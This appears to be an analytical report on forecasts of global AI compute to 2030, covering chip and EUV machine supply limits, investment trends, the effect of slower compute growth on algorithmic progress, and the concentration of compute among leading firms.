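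The study forecast that packaging and HBM would limit chip supply more than wafers would. This was right for 2024 and 2025, but N3 wafers also ran short in 2026. The study's central estimate was that one training run in 2030 could use 100 million H100-equivalents. If the world's total stock of H100-equivalents keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will reach almost 2 billion by the end of 2030, and such a run would use about 5% of it. So far, chip supply is growing fast enough to allow a run of that size.

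The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a compute forecast in April 2025 alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. The group expected chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65 each year and chip efficiency by a factor of 1.35, so that AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.2. The world's AI compute grew faster than this in 2025, when it tripled.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that the group forecast 435 gigawatts (GW) of AI compute for 2030. The group has since lowered this to 300 GW, according to an earlier version of the page. Gigawatts measure the power that data centres can draw, so these figures don't account for newer chips doing more computing per watt.

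### Newer forecasts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that limits on chip supply are significant but unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030.

A rough calculation supports this by showing that even the largest training runs use a small part of the world's compute. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have done that in a little over a day at a third of their top speed, which is 0.3% of what they could do in a year at that speed.

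If the compute used by the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year. In 2030 the run would need about a tenth of the world's AI compute for the year, or a fifth of the world's AI chips for six months. A leading company might be able to get that many chips. But if the world's AI compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, the same run would need every AI chip in the world for almost 11 months.

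In its forecast for a scenario about Europe's future, Europe 2031 projects about 370 GW of AI compute in 2031, up from 30 GW at the start of 2026. Annual growth is projected to fall from 3.4 times in the past to 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because EUV machines limit growth.

Part of that slowdown may come from a change of units, from computing power to gigawatts. The 3.4 is close to the growth in computing power since 2022, which Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts at 3.3 times a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while its electricity capacity tripled, so its computing power per gigawatt rose by about a third. If chips worldwide improved as much, the tripling of AI compute in 2025 was growth of about 2.2 times in gigawatts. The fall from there to 1.25 times is still a real slowdown, and it depends on the argument about EUV.

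Other forecasters start from investment. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the largest cloud companies were raising their investment by about 70% a year, while chips were becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power bought each year grows by a factor of 2.2 annually.

Spending on AI may slow before chip production does. Total investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five large cloud companies were on track to invest more in the third quarter than their operations generated in cash. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast continued growth to 2030 but listed a change in investors' mood among the most likely reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

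In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the electricity use of AI data centres to triple by 2030, a much smaller increase than Europe 2031's forecast suggests. The agency says bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in chip manufacturing and energy equipment could allow faster growth after 2030.

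Haubert (2026), in *The Binding Constraint*, describes a forecast by the energy data company Enverus, which starts from the capacity of EUV machines.

| Forecast | What it expects | How it treats fabs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training compute can grow four times a year to 2030 | Packaging and HBM are the main limits on chips | Epoch AI |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 435 GW in 2030 | Chip production grows 1.65 times a year | Europe 2031 |
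| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 300 GW in 2030 | Supply bottlenecks slow growth | Europe 2031 |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | About 370 GW in 2031 | EUV machines slow growth late in the decade | Europe 2031 |
| Enverus, 2026 | AI chip output of 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW | AI's share of EUV work rises to about 30% | Haubert |

### The argument that EUV machines will be the limit

Patel expects EUV machines to be the main limit on AI compute by 2030. He estimates that one gigawatt of data centres filled with Rubin chips needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the N3 wafers need about 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

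An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year:

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers had 250–300 machines in early 2026, and that ASML will deliver 70 more that year, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030. Chipmakers would then have about 700, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they used the machines for nothing else.

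Chipmakers will also need EUV machines to make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Haubert estimates that AI's share of EUV work was 20–25% in 2025 and will be about 30% in 2030. With 30% of 700 machines, chipmakers could make enough chips for 60 GW of AI data centres a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants about 52 GW a year for his company alone.

Enverus' forecast of 25 GW may count only the power drawn by the chips. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, according to Epoch AI, so the forecast could be equivalent to about 50 GW, which is fairly close to 60 GW.

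EUV machines do not yet limit the supply of AI chips. The machines that chipmakers had in early 2026 could support 70–85 GW of AI chips a year. TSMC's N3 output of roughly 2 million wafers a year is enough for only 36 GW, even if all of it went to AI chips. Longport reports that Patel expects EUV machines to limit supply after 2028. Until then, fabs are more likely to be short of cleanrooms.

Patel attributes the limit on ASML's output to the complexity of its machines and the caution of suppliers who remember past slumps. Money is not the constraint, because three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion while a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could pay far more for the machines. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, made mainly by the German company Zeiss, and a tiny flaw can ruin one. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work, and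 they take a long time to train. A shortage of talent could therefore limit AI compute even if TSMC has enough engineers.

### Ways around the limit

ASML has started to expand faster. It planned to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, 36% more than in 2025, according to TokenFeed's *The only machine that makes AI chips is making more machines* (2026). As of July, it planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and by another 30% in 2028 without building new cleanrooms, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That would bring output to about 100 machines in 2028, two years earlier than Patel assumed.

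ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that even this would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that the company was looking for ways to build more (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports that JPMorgan's analysts heard ASML was considering building more than 110 EUV machines in 2028.

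Building more machines raises the total only slowly. If ASML delivers 60 machines in 2026 and then 30% more every year until 2030, chipmakers will have about 820, 17% more than Patel expects. Making each machine faster helps as much or more. ASML is working on brighter light sources and sells upgrades for machines already in use, which Patel left out to keep his calculation simple.

| Case | Machines at the end of 2030 | Machines per GW | New AI compute a year if AI's share is 30% |
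|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 3.5 | 60 GW |
| ASML's output grows 30% a year after 2026 | 820 | 3.5 | 70 GW |
| The same, with machines 30% faster | 820 | 2.7 | 90 GW |

Newer nodes work in the other direction, because both logic and DRAM wafers need more EUV layers than before.

Patel's interviewer suggested making AI chips in older 7 nm fabs, which don't need EUV because they can expose each layer several times. Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast on 16-bit work as the A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020. Patel replied that the real gap is much wider, because large models run on hundreds of chips at once and lose time moving data between them. He said Blackwell runs some Chinese models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the generation before it.

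That example partly weakens his point. Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same node, so most of the gap comes from better design and networking, and a new 7 nm chip could copy some of that. Patel accepts this, and thinks companies might turn to 7 nm, despite higher costs and electricity use, if they needed compute badly enough.

EUV machines will probably set a ceiling on AI compute around 2030, but other limits may keep compute below it. Europe 2031 calculates that chipmakers' EUV machines could produce 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 to 2031. Its forecast is only about 40% of that, partly because of expected shortages of HBM and packaging.

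### Lost months and slower growth

An interruption delays growth once, whereas a limit on expansion holds it back every year. If compute grows *g* times a year, a tenfold increase takes

years = ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

If AI compute grows 2.3 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.8 years. If an earthquake stopped the whole industry for three months, including construction of new fabs, and growth then resumed at the old rate, the tenfold increase and every later milestone would arrive three months late. If a shortage of EUV machines, power or engineers instead cut growth to 1.6 times a year, the tenfold increase would take 4.9 years.

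After 2.8 years, the industry that lost three months has about 19% less compute than planned, while the one with slower growth has 63% less. Slower growth causes as large a shortfall as the three-month stop after only about seven months.

A real interruption would usually do less harm than this, because builders could keep working on new fabs while the existing ones were idle. The industry would lose three months of output, but its expansion would stay on schedule. Compute would be 19% below plan just after the stop but, because of fast growth, only about 8% below it a year later. Losing Taiwan's fabs for years, however, would also slow expansion.

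### What slower growth would do to AI progress

Better algorithms let developers train a better model with the same chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers often combine the two:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training compute quadruples each year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 14-fold. If a chip shortage meant that training compute only doubled each year, effective compute would still grow sevenfold. A tenfold gain in effective compute would then take 14 months instead of 10 or 11, so progress would slow by about a quarter.

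This assumes that a chip shortage does not hold back research on algorithms, which is doubtful. Researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that faster growth in compute brings faster progress in algorithms. In their model, progress would be half as fast if compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, because compute would double once a year instead of twice.

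OpenAI forecasts that its spending on compute will grow more slowly up to 2030 than it has in the past. Progress is measured here by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. Under OpenAI's forecast, the model implies that systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033.

AI has improved faster than that. The evaluator METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If this continues, models will manage a month of work, about 167 hours, before the end of 2027, so the date of 2033 now looks much too late. This doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because growth in compute has not slowed much yet.

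Some new algorithms may also work well only in very large models, in which case part of the apparent algorithmic progress would disappear if models stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines what this means for a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very quickly through better algorithms while total compute stays the same.

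AI models that do research could make up for some of the missing chips by finding better algorithms sooner. But these models run on the same kinds of chips as research experiments, so giving more compute to one leaves a company less for the other. If ten times as much compute for experiments makes research 2.5 times as fast, halving that compute would slow research by about a quarter. The loss could be smaller if the models learned to choose better experiments.

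### Who gets the chips

The leading AI developers can keep growing quickly for a few years even if chip supply doesn't, because other companies use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of it at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) probably used less than half.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's example, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. The largest data centres are also growing faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

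When chips are scarce, companies that signed long contracts early have an advantage. Patel says that most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year contracts, while Anthropic was more cautious and later had to look for capacity from providers it would once have avoided. A company on a short contract can lose its chips to a higher bidder when the contract ends. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, yet some AI developers had signed new two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. Universities and start-ups will find it harder to pay such prices.

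Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require investment in AI to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. If investment stayed flat, the world's AI compute would still grow for years, because companies would keep adding new and better chips to the ones they already had.
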